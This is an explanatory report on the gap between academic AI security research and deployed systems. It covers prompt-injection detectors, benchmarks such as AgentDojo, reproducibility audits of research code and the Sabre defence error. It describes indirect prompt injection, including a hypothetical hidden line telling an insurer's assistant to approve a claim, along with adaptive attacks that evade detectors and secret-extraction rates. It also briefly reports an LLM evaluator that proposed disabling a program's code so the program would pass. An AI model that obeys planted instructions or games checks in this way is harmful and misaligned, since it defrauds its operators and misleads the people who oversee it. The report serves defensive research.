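# Why academic AI security findings often fail to reach production systems

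## How a research finding becomes a protection in a deployed system

AI security is the study of how people can attack AI systems and how to stop them. An attacker might alter a few pixels so that a car's camera misreads a road sign, work out from a model's answers whose medical records were in its training data, or plant instructions on a web page that a chatbot follows. The field overlaps with ordinary computer security, but many of the weaknesses lie in what a model has learned from data, which programmers can't fix line by line as they would faulty code. Universities do much of the research, while companies run most of the production systems, meaning AI systems that real customers or staff use.

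People have complained for at least five years that little academic AI security research reaches production systems. Anderson (2021), drawing on experience testing Microsoft's own systems, reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, and that their tools often didn't fit what businesses needed. Whether the complaint is fair depends a good deal on what counts as research reaching a product.

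### What researchers produce and who can act on it

Attack research finds and demonstrates weaknesses, while defence research develops ways to prevent or withstand attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited by 16 review papers and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Defence papers are harder to produce because readers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without spoiling the product, whereas an attack paper can make its point by breaking one version of one model. Researchers also build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, and publish measurements, such as how many commercial chatbots reveal their hidden instructions.

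A research finding protects nobody until someone who controls a product acts on it. The model's developer can retrain the model or add filters to its service. A company that builds on the model can screen inputs and restrict what the system may do, and its security team must run those controls and respond to alerts. Auditors don't change the system themselves, but they can refuse to accept undocumented controls. Saurabh Bagchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argues in CACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* that getting a mitigation into software almost always takes cooperation between academics and industry staff.

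### Three meanings of reaching production

In the simplest case, researchers report a flaw and the vendor fixes it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes notifying 28 language model providers about a side-channel attack, which extracts information from by-products such as the timing of network traffic. Within five months, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Other providers declined, and several never answered. Vendors may also acknowledge a flaw without fixing it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), all six platforms that received reports acknowledged that outsiders could extract their hidden instructions, but the researchers consider the problem unresolved. They quote a reason given in an OpenAI policy: model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

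In adoption, by contrast, a company builds a published defence into its product. Microsoft says that Spotlighting, a technique that helps a model tell untrusted text from its user's instructions, began in a Microsoft Research paper of March 2024 and became a feature of Prompt Shields, its filter for developers. Sometimes a company adopts the idea and writes its own code. Google credits part of the design of a checking model in its Chrome browser to two earlier designs, including CaMeL from Google DeepMind. Spotlighting and CaMeL both came from the adopting company's own laboratories, which presumably made them easier to adopt than university research.

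Research can also reach deployed systems through testing. A group at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) carries out tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat workspace that contains text planted to divert it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo, added attacks and ran it against an Anthropic model. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* makes the benchmark available in the UK government's evaluation library. The industry consortium MLCommons has developed several versions of a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) addresses a weakness in earlier versions, where a system's result could depend on choices about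 the test procedure. Companies can use routine tests to find which of their defences fail, although the tests don't block attacks themselves.

### Five questions about one detector

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the obstacles. It uses an AI assistant to read claimants' letters and repair estimates and to draft payments. A claimant could hide white text in an estimate telling the assistant to approve the full amount. This attack, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's document as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish between them.

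A university group publishes a detector, a small model that reads each document first, scores it from 0 to 1, and holds back anything above a threshold. On a public benchmark, it catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly holds back 1% of harmless ones. The insurer's security team likes these figures and has five questions. Can we run the detector? Does it work on our model? Do we face this threat? Can we tolerate its delay and false alarms? Can we document it for an auditor?

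To run the detector, the team needs its artifact, which is the code, data, trained models and instructions that researchers release with a paper. Here the artifact consists of the trained detector, the program that prepares documents for it, and the test set behind the 95%. Research groups sometimes leave parts out, so some conferences offer artifact evaluation, a check that the artifact is available, runs, or reproduces the reported results. If the insurer gets the same 95% from the same code, data and computing environment, the result is computationally reproducible. It is replicable, which is harder to achieve, if someone reaches the same finding with newly collected documents or a different method.

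Detectors can be difficult to obtain and configure. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them. Six required a licence agreement, Liu could not get access to another, and the documented settings for input length and format varied between them. Research code can also be a security risk. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined 1,388 artifacts from four leading security conferences and found that insecure practices were common, although scanner warnings did not always indicate a practical danger.

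The question "Does it work on our model?" matters even though the detector never touches the assistant's model, because some documents will get past the detector, and what happens then depends on the model that reads them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 40 of 100 doctored estimates lead to a payment, the rate is 40%; if the detector stops 36 of those 40, it falls to 4%. With the same detector, the rate would be higher on a model that follows malicious instructions more often. Researchers also calculate the rate in different ways. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) defines it as the share of malicious inputs that the detector fails to flag, whether or not any model would have followed them. The number of attempts also affects the rate. CAISI found that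 its average over five attack tasks rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker could try 25 times instead of once.

The university group probably tested with an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and experiment on them. The insurer rents a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. The researchers cannot examine the deployed model, so they study the open one as a surrogate.

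Even a test on a closed model with the same product name may reveal little about the deployed version, because one name may cover several snapshots, or fixed versions of a model. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 under the old name, and CAISI found it significantly more robust than its predecessor against attacks that testers had already tried. An identifier that ends in a date, like "claude-opus-4-1-20250805" in Inspect Evals' instructions, specifies the snapshot.

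The insurer's documents matter as much as its model. One of the detectors in Liu's test, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of doctored emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, with its threshold set each time to flag 1% of harmless inputs. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector whose developers used text of the kind that agents read, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and 37.7% in BIPIA. So the invented detector's 95% could be correct and still be a poor guide to its performance on claim letters, unless they resemble its training data.

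The insurer faces the threat only if its own attackers fit the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Liu's attacker can write part of what a tool returns, such as a calendar entry or a product review, but cannot alter the user's request, the agent or the detector. This fits the insurer well because strangers write its incoming mail and some of them stand to gain money. It would fit badly at a firm whose assistant reads only memos by its own staff. Such mismatches do occur, and a survey of 271 practitioners in *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) suggests that researchers often assume that attackers have information they would seldom have in practice.

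Researchers can also test against too weak an attacker. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A fraudster could download the university's public detector and reword the hidden line until its score drops below the threshold. Liu used only the fixed attacks in public benchmarks, and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds. CAISI's experiment gives some idea of how large the difference can be, though it measured a model's own resistance and not a detector's. The strongest ready-made attack on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack that testers developed for that model.

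Then there are the false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and the invented detector's 1% looks small. Suppose, though, that 20,000 documents arrive each day and 20 of them are malicious. The detector catches 19 of the 20 and holds back about 200 harmless ones as well, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share p of documents is malicious, the detector catches a share d of those, and its false positive rate is f, then

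share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is very small, the result depends almost entirely on f. At three minutes per document, the insurer's staff would spend ten hours a day on the 200 false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for testing detectors at low false positive rates because a detector with respectable overall accuracy may still block too many legitimate requests to be usable.

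The risk of a false alarm also grows with the length of the document. If the insurer has to run a long claim file through the detector in ten pieces, each with a 1% risk, the file has nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm (assuming the errors are independent). At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs that Liu took from AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. A company also can't assume that a detector's false positive rate on one kind of text will hold for another. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 4.8% in a customer-service benchmark, and its rate was 69% in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, where the harmless material included manuals and how-to text. Its successor flagged under 1% in both of Liu's agent benchmarks, so low false positive rates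 are attainable. Scoring each piece also takes time, which hardly matters for claims that the insurer processes overnight but may matter a lot for a customer waiting in a chat window.

The detector can be one of several protections. Microsoft (2025) says it defends against indirect prompt injection by isolating untrusted text, running detectors, and limiting the damage, for example by asking for the user's consent. An insurer that already requires a human signature on every payment could raise the detector's threshold, accepting more missed attacks in exchange for fewer alarms.

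The insurer needs to give the auditor compliance evidence, meaning records that show the insurer has met a stated requirement. A benchmark score is weak evidence of this kind. An auditor might want to know which version of the detector ran, at what threshold, who reviewed the alarms and what happened after a miss. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of evidence for AI tools in software development. The scale rises from demonstrations on chosen examples, through controlled benchmarks and tests in realistic projects, to operational evidence, which covers real users, costs, incidents and an audit trail. The university's paper is at the benchmark level. Only the insurer can produce the operational records, because only the insurer runs the system.

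### How anyone would know

Researchers have studied these obstacles in several ways, each with its own limits. Audits of papers can establish whether code and data exist and still run, but not whether any company wanted them. Experiments like Liu's compare defences under controlled conditions, but use substitutes for a company's real traffic. Access records, such as terms of service and the rules of testing programmes, show who may examine a closed model. Surveys and qualitative studies bring out reasons that experiments would not, but they depend on who agrees to talk and how well they remember. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for such reasons behind the barriers to defences in industry. Legal texts set out duties but not what an auditor will accept. Case reports can link a finding to a change in a product, but people are more likely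 to write up cases where something happened.

Nobody appears to have tracked a representative sample of AI security findings from publication to see which were deployed. The closest attempt, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), compared 59 papers with 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. Five papers proposed checking an agent's actions automatically against the user's request, and eight proposed attaching trust labels to data or tools. Wang, Li and Tian found neither mechanism in any of the 21 systems, but 15 of the systems asked the user to approve actions.

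The result is striking, but it concerns categories of defence and does not trace individual findings. The zeros are based on public documentation and depend partly on a definition. Wang and colleagues did not count Salesforce's internal data labels because users cannot see them. Google's checking model in Chrome, which Google acknowledges draws on CaMeL, looks much like a counterexample.

A better count would be hard to make. Zhang points out that companies have little incentive to publish their defences, so a protection in daily use may never appear in the literature. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) adds that an academic prototype may prompt a company to build its own version, which then goes into products. Someone searching those products for the university's code would find none and wrongly record a failure. In human-computer interaction, *Breaking Out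 of the Ivory Tower* (2023) offers one way around this problem, a large-scale analysis of the patents that cite the field's papers. Patent citations could also reveal borrowed ideas in AI security, though they would miss an unannounced fix to a chatbot, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone shipped the invention.

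## Audits of published code and data

Researchers have measured missing or unusable code more directly than most other obstacles to adoption, because they can look up a paper, search for its code and try it without any company's permission. In an indirect audit, they only check whether the code and data are available, while in a direct audit they run the code and compare its output with the results in the paper.

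### The 2023 baseline

Later papers tend to cite the figures from *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which examined 744 machine-learning papers published from 2013 to 2022 at four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). The audit took more than eight person-years.

A paper qualified if its authors trained a model and reported how well it performed. This covers research on attacking and defending AI systems, but also a good deal of work that uses machine learning for other security purposes, such as guessing passwords or spotting websites that break cookie rules, and the audit doesn't separate the two. Its coverage ends in 2022, before most of the research on attacking chatbots and agents, so it is a historical baseline and can't describe the field today.

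Two team members assessed each paper. They looked for code through links in the paper, search engines and the authors' websites, and once found the link only in a Twitter thread. They obtained code for 298 papers (40%). Around 1% of all the papers linked to an empty repository or promised code that had not yet appeared, in some cases years after publication.

The team then tried to run all 298 artifacts. They followed the authors' instructions, spent at most an hour on setup and debugging, and stopped training after ten hours because some models would have needed months. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. Within these limits, 56% of the artifacts did not run. About 20% ran and matched the paper, 4% ran and gave different results, and roughly another fifth ran but lacked something the team needed for a comparison. One program, from a paper that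 claimed a performance gain, printed "DONE!" but no measurements.

To get the share of all papers with running code, multiply the share that released code by the share of released code that ran:

0.40 × 0.44 ≈ 0.18.

The same calculation for matching results gives 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. Out of every 100 papers, about 40 came with code, 18 had code that ran, and 8 had code that reproduced the published result.

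Most of the failures had mundane causes. The most common problem was outdated or unspecified dependencies, the other software that a program needs. Some repositories from as late as 2022 still relied on the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, long after its developers had replaced that version. Other artifacts needed files that their authors had never uploaded. In 13% of the repositories, the instructions contained only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files and no directions, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program.

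A company's own chance of failure could be higher or lower than 56%. A security team that badly wanted a detector would spend more than an hour looking for a missing package, and might also write to the authors. But more time would not supply an unreleased dataset, or the $1,000 oscilloscope that one artifact needed to collect its data. The auditors were also generous in recording the most favourable outcome when their attempts at an artifact differed.

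### Why researchers withhold data

Data is a separate problem from code. Olszewski and colleagues found that 28% of the papers used only data that was already public. For the rest, researchers had collected their own data, and for about half of those papers, or 36% of all papers, they did not make it available.

Of the 269 papers with unavailable data, about 90% gave no reason. Another 7% involved sensitive data, such as information that identifies individuals, and 3% involved proprietary data, such as records of malware intrusions. Some of the papers that gave no reason presumably had similar constraints. Olszewski and colleagues accept that a company or university may want to protect private data, a start-up or its intellectual property, but the papers don't show how often that was the case and how often researchers just didn't get round to releasing the data. Asking authors to state a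 reason would take very little effort and would at least show which data could be released.

Researchers have tried some compromises. For two papers that went through artifact evaluation at USENIX Security, only the evaluators received the sensitive user data. This lets the evaluators check the result, but a company that wants to use the work still can't get the data. Other researchers publish a small sample, which shows what the data looks like but isn't enough to reproduce the result.

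Public data can become less usable over time. The University of Florida cybersecurity institute FICS describes an example in *The Reproducibility Revolution*, an account of its researchers' work. When other researchers tried to repeat a study of websites' cookie practices that had an award-winning artifact, 14.9% of the study's web addresses no longer worked because the web had changed, through no fault of the original authors.

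To screen documents, the insurer needs the trained detector more than the training data, but only 17% of the artifacts in the 2023 audit included a trained model. The insurer would also like to know what the training data looked like, because a detector's performance can depend heavily on it, as PIGuard's very different scores on two benchmarks show.

### Later audits

In 2025, much the same group (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues) published a broader review, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*. It covered 2,009 papers on all security topics from four applied conferences (ACSAC, AsiaCCS, EuroS&P and WiSec) between 2013 and 2023. The group kept the one-hour limit but accepted results within 10% of the published figure. They found artifacts for 579 papers and got 35% of those artifacts to run. Only 78 of the 2,009 papers (3.9%) had an artifact that both ran and was designed to regenerate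 the paper's results.

| Audit | Papers | Papers with artifacts | Artifacts that ran | Papers with running artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023: machine learning, leading conferences | 744 | 40% | 44% | 18% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025: all topics, applied conferences | 2,009 | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025: machine-learning papers only | 324 | 36% | 39% | 14% |

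The machine-learning papers in the bottom row are the closest match to the 2023 audit, and their figures are slightly lower. On this evidence, practically oriented conferences do no better.

At the applied conferences, the share of papers with artifacts rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with artifacts that ran rose from under 1% to 21%. A company is therefore more likely to find working artifacts for recent papers than the ten-year averages suggest. Part of the increase could be because newer code has had less time to break. Links can also fail quickly. More than half of the 56 dead links in the review belonged to papers from the latest four years.

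The improvement has not reached every part of the literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models trained against each other, in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to tell it from real data. Security researchers use GANs mainly to detect intrusions and other anomalies, and also to create extra examples of rare attacks for training detectors. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review since extended to June 2026, covers 289 publications on GAN-based defences. Only 17 of the 231 that reported original experiments (7.4%) shared any artifact publicly. Four-fifths of the 289 publications appeared in journals, so the reason may be that the conferences' habit of sharing code has not spread to journals.

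The studies are also hard to compare. The reviewers identified 150 pairs of results that seemed to use the same dataset and measure, but the researchers had never divided and prepared the data in the same way for both results in a pair. A company choosing between two of these detectors could not tell from the papers which was better, and without code it could not easily run the comparison itself.

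Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also graded how realistic each evaluation was. They placed 45% of the publications at the lowest level, an offline test on a single dataset, and none at the highest, which required a sustained pilot or live operation. This is unusually direct evidence of the gap between research and production, but it may miss some deployments. The reviewers could not retrieve 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read, and companies may run such detectors without publishing about them. Still, a buyer who read the 289 publications would find no record of any such defence holding up in sustained use.

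### What artifact evaluation achieves

Security conferences have responded with artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors may submit their artifact to a volunteer committee, which awards "available", "functional" and "reproduced" badges. USENIX Security introduced its committee in 2020 and was the only one of the four leading conferences with such a committee during the period the 2023 audit covered.

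Olszewski and colleagues tested whether code became more available from 2020 onwards. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the "before" and "after" groups to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. This happened 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068), so they found no statistically significant change in availability. This does not show that committees have no effect, because the test had only three years of "after" data and three of the four conferences had no committee.

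They also noticed that artifacts evaluated at USENIX Security worked more often than unevaluated ones, but they had too few cases to test the difference and called the observation anecdotal. Researchers with tidy, working code are presumably also more willing to submit it for evaluation, which could produce the same pattern even if the committee didn't improve any of the artifacts.

Later papers have misreported these results in both directions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) states that evaluation committees brought no significant improvement in availability or functionality, but the 2023 audit ran no significance test on functionality. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites the same audit as showing that evaluation improves the rate of successful reproduction, but the audit only observed a higher rate and did not test the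 difference.

In their 2025 review, Olszewski and colleagues had enough data for a proper test of artifact evaluation at two conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, which both set up evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so they could not say whether evaluation made any difference.

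Their explanation is that ACSAC's evaluators spend a month going back and forth with the authors, who can fix problems as they come up, while WiSec's evaluators try what they receive and report the outcome. This is plausible, and any conference could copy the procedure if it found enough volunteers. But the evidence comes from two conferences that also differ in size and in how they advertise the scheme, and authors at both chose whether to take part.

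A badge describes an artifact on the day it was evaluated. When Olszewski and colleagues tried badged artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec, about half of the 140 with a "functional" badge and about two-thirds of the 22 with a "reproduced" badge ran. One artifact with all three badges contained only material for supplementary figures. Badges also sometimes understated what an artifact could do. The team reproduced every claim of one paper that had only the "functional" badge, and it may have lacked the higher badge because its authors never applied for it.

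In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) examined 97 artifacts from two conferences, ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. All had the top badge, which means independent evaluators had once reproduced their results. About 12% had disappeared or lacked key parts. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that other people might struggle to obtain, and 22% did not run within an hour. Mirkovic and colleagues could reuse the remaining 43, or 44% of the 97.

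Authors can reduce this decay by listing exact software versions and packaging the code with everything it needs in a container, a self-contained environment that should behave the same on any machine. Both audits by Olszewski and colleagues recommend planning for such decay, though the second found containers that would not build. The package also needs maintenance, which may stop when the research grant ends or the students graduate.

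Evaluation committees do not usually ask whether an artifact is safe to run. One artifact in the 2025 review turned off a protection against memory attacks on the user's computer and left it off, without mentioning this in the instructions. The automated scanners used in *Beyond Reproducibility* raised 132,431 warnings, and the researchers examined 250 of them by hand. They judged 138 to be false alarms and 102 to be poor practice with no demonstrated danger in the artifact's current use. The other ten could plausibly harm someone who reused the code. In one case, an attacker could distribute a doctored test file and run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it.

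Ten out of 250 is somewhat reassuring, but the sample took five artifacts for each of the 50 most common types of warning, so it can't be used to estimate what share of artifacts are dangerous. The insurer's engineers should still review research code before connecting it to a system that drafts payments.

### The Sabre case

Released code also lets outsiders find mistakes that reviewers missed. IEEE S&P 2024 accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The paper claimed that, on a standard set of small photographs, the best attacks against Sabre succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the strongest existing defence.

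Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, argued that some of the figures in the Sabre paper could not be right. In one test, the model was more accurate under attack than without an attack. A careful reader could have noticed this without any code, and Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed that GPT-4 could also detect it when given a published checklist for such evaluations. The Sabre paper also claimed robustness against adaptive attacks, although its authors had not designed an attack specifically for Sabre.

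Carlini needed the code to find out why the figures were wrong. He found an error in the evaluation that had weakened the test attack, so it failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. After he corrected one line, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

According to Carlini, Sabre's authors accepted this result and released a revised version with a component that the paper had not described. They said it had always been part of the defence. He found an error in that version too, and the exchange went through two more rounds. He could not reproduce the paper's figure when he ran the original test on the last version. This account is Carlini's, but he published his changes line by line, so readers can check them against the released code.

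Without the code, Carlini could have said that the numbers looked suspicious, and the authors could have disagreed. Meanwhile, a company might have adopted the defence because a leading conference had accepted the paper.

The case also shows that a computationally reproducible result can still be wrong, since rerunning a faulty evaluation produces the same faulty number. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they compared outputs with published figures and did not check whether the code was correct. Some of the 8% of papers that passed their audit could therefore contain errors like Sabre's. Carlini found Sabre's error because he read the code and asked whether the test was fair.

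### Automated evaluation and verifiable records

Checking artifacts takes a lot of volunteer time, and demand is growing. Submissions to USENIX Security's artifact committee rose from 40 in 2020 to 114 in 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could take over part of the work. One model reads the paper and its instructions and filters out hopeless cases. A second then tries to install and run the code in an isolated environment, using each error message to choose its next step.

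They tested the system on papers from the 2023 audit to compare its verdicts with the human auditors'. On 126 papers, it was right about whether the code ran 72% of the time. Always answering "does not run" would have been right 74% of the time, because only 26% of the artifacts had run for the auditors. Of the 20 artifacts that the system judged runnable, 9 had run for the auditors, a precision of 45%. It missed 24 of the 33 that had run.

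During development, the model once proposed to get a program running by disabling all of its code. The program would then have finished without an error but done nothing. Heye and colleagues changed their instructions to prevent this, but the proposal shows why getting code to run is a poor target for an automated evaluator.

The system is more useful as an assistant. Working alone, the second model set up about 28% of the runnable artifacts, and when it failed, it left a log that might save a human evaluator some time. That model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and already old by 2026, so newer models should do better. *Beyond Reproducibility* tested three newer models on a related task, separating real security concerns from false alarms in the paper's 250 hand-examined warnings. When the models could explore the code themselves, accuracy ranged from 60% to 94% depending on the model.

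Automated judging is already used well outside security. The open reproductions of papers from ICML 2026, a general machine-learning conference, used it to cover 2,226 papers, three times as many as the 2023 audit. Volunteers could not easily match that number, but the results from Heye and colleagues suggest that humans should check a sample of the verdicts before anyone relies on the totals. A company also could not learn much about security research from a success rate for machine learning as a whole.

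Artifact evaluation can establish that code works today, but it also can't establish that the code produced the numbers in the paper. The authors might have reported a luckier run or made the numbers up. Keita and Homan propose that conferences require a verifiable record of each experiment. A separate program would monitor the experiment and record the code, the settings, the printed results and the computer's activity. It would then reduce the record to a short digital fingerprint, which an independent service would sign with a key that the authors do not hold. If anyone later changed a figure in the record, the signature would no longer match.

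A team working with confidential medical records or a company's intrusion logs could keep its data private and still prove that it had run the experiment it described. The 90% who did not respond in the 2023 audit offered no such proof. Keita and Homan have built a working version and estimate that conferences would take three to eight years to make such records compulsory.

They acknowledge several limitations. Researchers could still try many variations outside the monitored environment and record only the best, and someone who controlled the computer's operating system could feed the program false readings. Most importantly, a genuine record doesn't fix a badly designed experiment. Signed records would not have prevented the Sabre error, since the faulty evaluation would have received a valid signature. The records deal with dishonesty about results, and none of the audits suggests that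 dishonesty is the main reason companies don't use academic defences.

### Running code and useful code

A company considering a defence wants to know whether it will work somewhere new, and reproducing the original result does not show that. FICS describes the Tree of Validity, a framework by Olszewski and others that makes the difference precise by dividing an experiment into its setting, method, data and analysis. Anyone who repeats the experiment can keep or change each part, which gives 16 kinds of study. An exact reproduction changes nothing. The insurer would keep the detector and the way of scoring it, but change the data to its own claim letters and the setting to its own systems.

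A result may fail an exact reproduction and still pass one of the other tests. If the code no longer works but the idea behind it is sound, a company with good engineers could rebuild the detector from the paper. The engineers would need a full description to do so, but Olszewski and colleagues found that only 312 of the 744 papers fully described their models' hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training.

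The audits can undervalue the artifacts that companies would like best. Some research groups release a polished tool for others to use on their own files. The 2025 review did not count such a tool as designed for reproducibility unless it came with the paper's experiments. A security team may prefer the tool to code that regenerates a table from 2021. Keita and Homan mention a 2023 panel on systems research that similarly said evaluators should worry less about matching exact numbers and more about whether other people can find and reuse the artifact.

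People do take an interest in research code. The repositories in *Beyond Reproducibility* had an average of 19 forks each (copies that other users make to work on), and 71% had at least one. These counts don't show who made the copies, why they made them, or whether any of the code went into a product.

Better artifacts would remove one obstacle, though perhaps not the largest. If every paper came with code that ran in ten minutes, the insurer could try many more detectors, but it might still find that most of them addressed attacks it didn't face, or that two good ones could not run together. Some artifacts will also be incomplete, because researchers who use a closed model can publish their code and prompts but not the model itself. If they did not record which snapshot they used, nobody else can be sure of testing the same one.

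## Experiments on models with undisclosed versions and training data

Suppose the university group had placed its detector in front of a closed model and published every prompt. The insurer could rerun the experiment a year later and get a different attack success rate without knowing why.

The developer of a closed model may have changed the service without changing its name. Customers' programs send requests to the model through an interface called an API. The replies depend on the model's weights, but also on the developer's standing instructions, its filters on inputs and outputs, and any routing of requests among several models. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the API's address, after which the model may refuse requests it used to accept or return output that a customer's program can't read.

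Another possibility is that data leakage, the presence of test material in a model's training data, inflated the original figure. Developers train large models on web text and rarely publish a full list of sources. If a benchmark's questions and answers were online, the model may have been trained on them, in which case its score would overstate how well it handles new cases.

Or the group may never have tested the insurer's model. Researchers often study a small open model as a surrogate and then describe the result as if it applied to language models in general. They use small open models because these take little compute to run and because some attack methods need access to a model's internal calculations.

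### A review of 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for these three pitfalls and six others in research on language models and security. They searched eight leading security and software-engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and found 72 papers whose main work depended on a language model. About half study the security of the models themselves, and the rest use models for security work such as finding vulnerabilities in code. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately and settled differences by discussion.

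Every paper had at least one pitfall. In 53 papers (73.6%), the researchers left out at least one detail that a reader would need to identify the model exactly, and none of them discussed the omission. A paper could name an open model and its source and still be counted for not stating the numerical precision of the model's weights, so 73.6% is not the share of papers that left readers with no idea which model was used.

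The reviewers found that 47 papers (65.2%) had actual or likely data leakage and 34 (47.2%) contained claims about models the researchers had not tested. Leakage was only "likely" in 27 of the 47 papers, typically because the test data was online before the model's training ended. The overgeneralisation was only partial in 19 of the 34, which could mean a loosely worded sentence about what "LLMs" can't do. The reviewers also agreed less on these two pitfalls than on vague model names. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.28 on leakage and 0.27 on overgeneralisation, compared with 0.69 on model names.

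Across all nine pitfalls, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases the reviewers identified. Researchers have an excuse when they can't check an undisclosed training set, but they can report a model's version in one line.

Another pitfall, which would matter to any company buying a code scanner, is the limit on how much code a model can process at once. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets are longer than that, so the faulty line may be missing from the model's input.

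### How much the version matters

Evertz and colleagues then measured how much an undisclosed model version could affect results. They rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper said only that it used GPT-4, and ran it on three OpenAI snapshots. The detector caught 82% of the hateful posts with gpt-4-0613 but only 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview, which also produced fewer false positives. The replies suggest that the later snapshots applied a narrower definition of hate. For example, gpt-4-0613 labeled an abusive tweet about an unvaccinated person as identity hate, while GPT-4.1 labeled it only as toxic.

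OpenAI offered gpt-4-0125-preview as a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so "GPT-4" in a paper might or might not refer to that snapshot. A moderation team that guessed the wrong version would miss more than half of the hateful posts and might conclude that the research was bad.

In another experiment, they gave each model a secret key and told it to keep the key confidential, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. The table shows how often each snapshot revealed the key. The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later copy of that list.

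| Product name | Snapshot | Attack success rate | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 4.63% | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 16.11% | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 9.56% | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 8.05% | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.81% | by 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-0125-preview | 2.13% | 26 March 2026 |
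| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 2.31% | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.01% | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 0.10% | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.20% | 14 January 2027 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the two GPT-3.5 snapshots. If each had 1,000 independent trials, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0463 × 0.9537 / 1000 + 0.1611 × 0.8389 / 1000) ≈ 0.013,

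or 1.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 11.5 points, more than eight times as large, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 14 points. The trials were not fully independent, because attempts of the same type resemble one another. But even if this doubled the standard error, the gap would still be more than four times the error.

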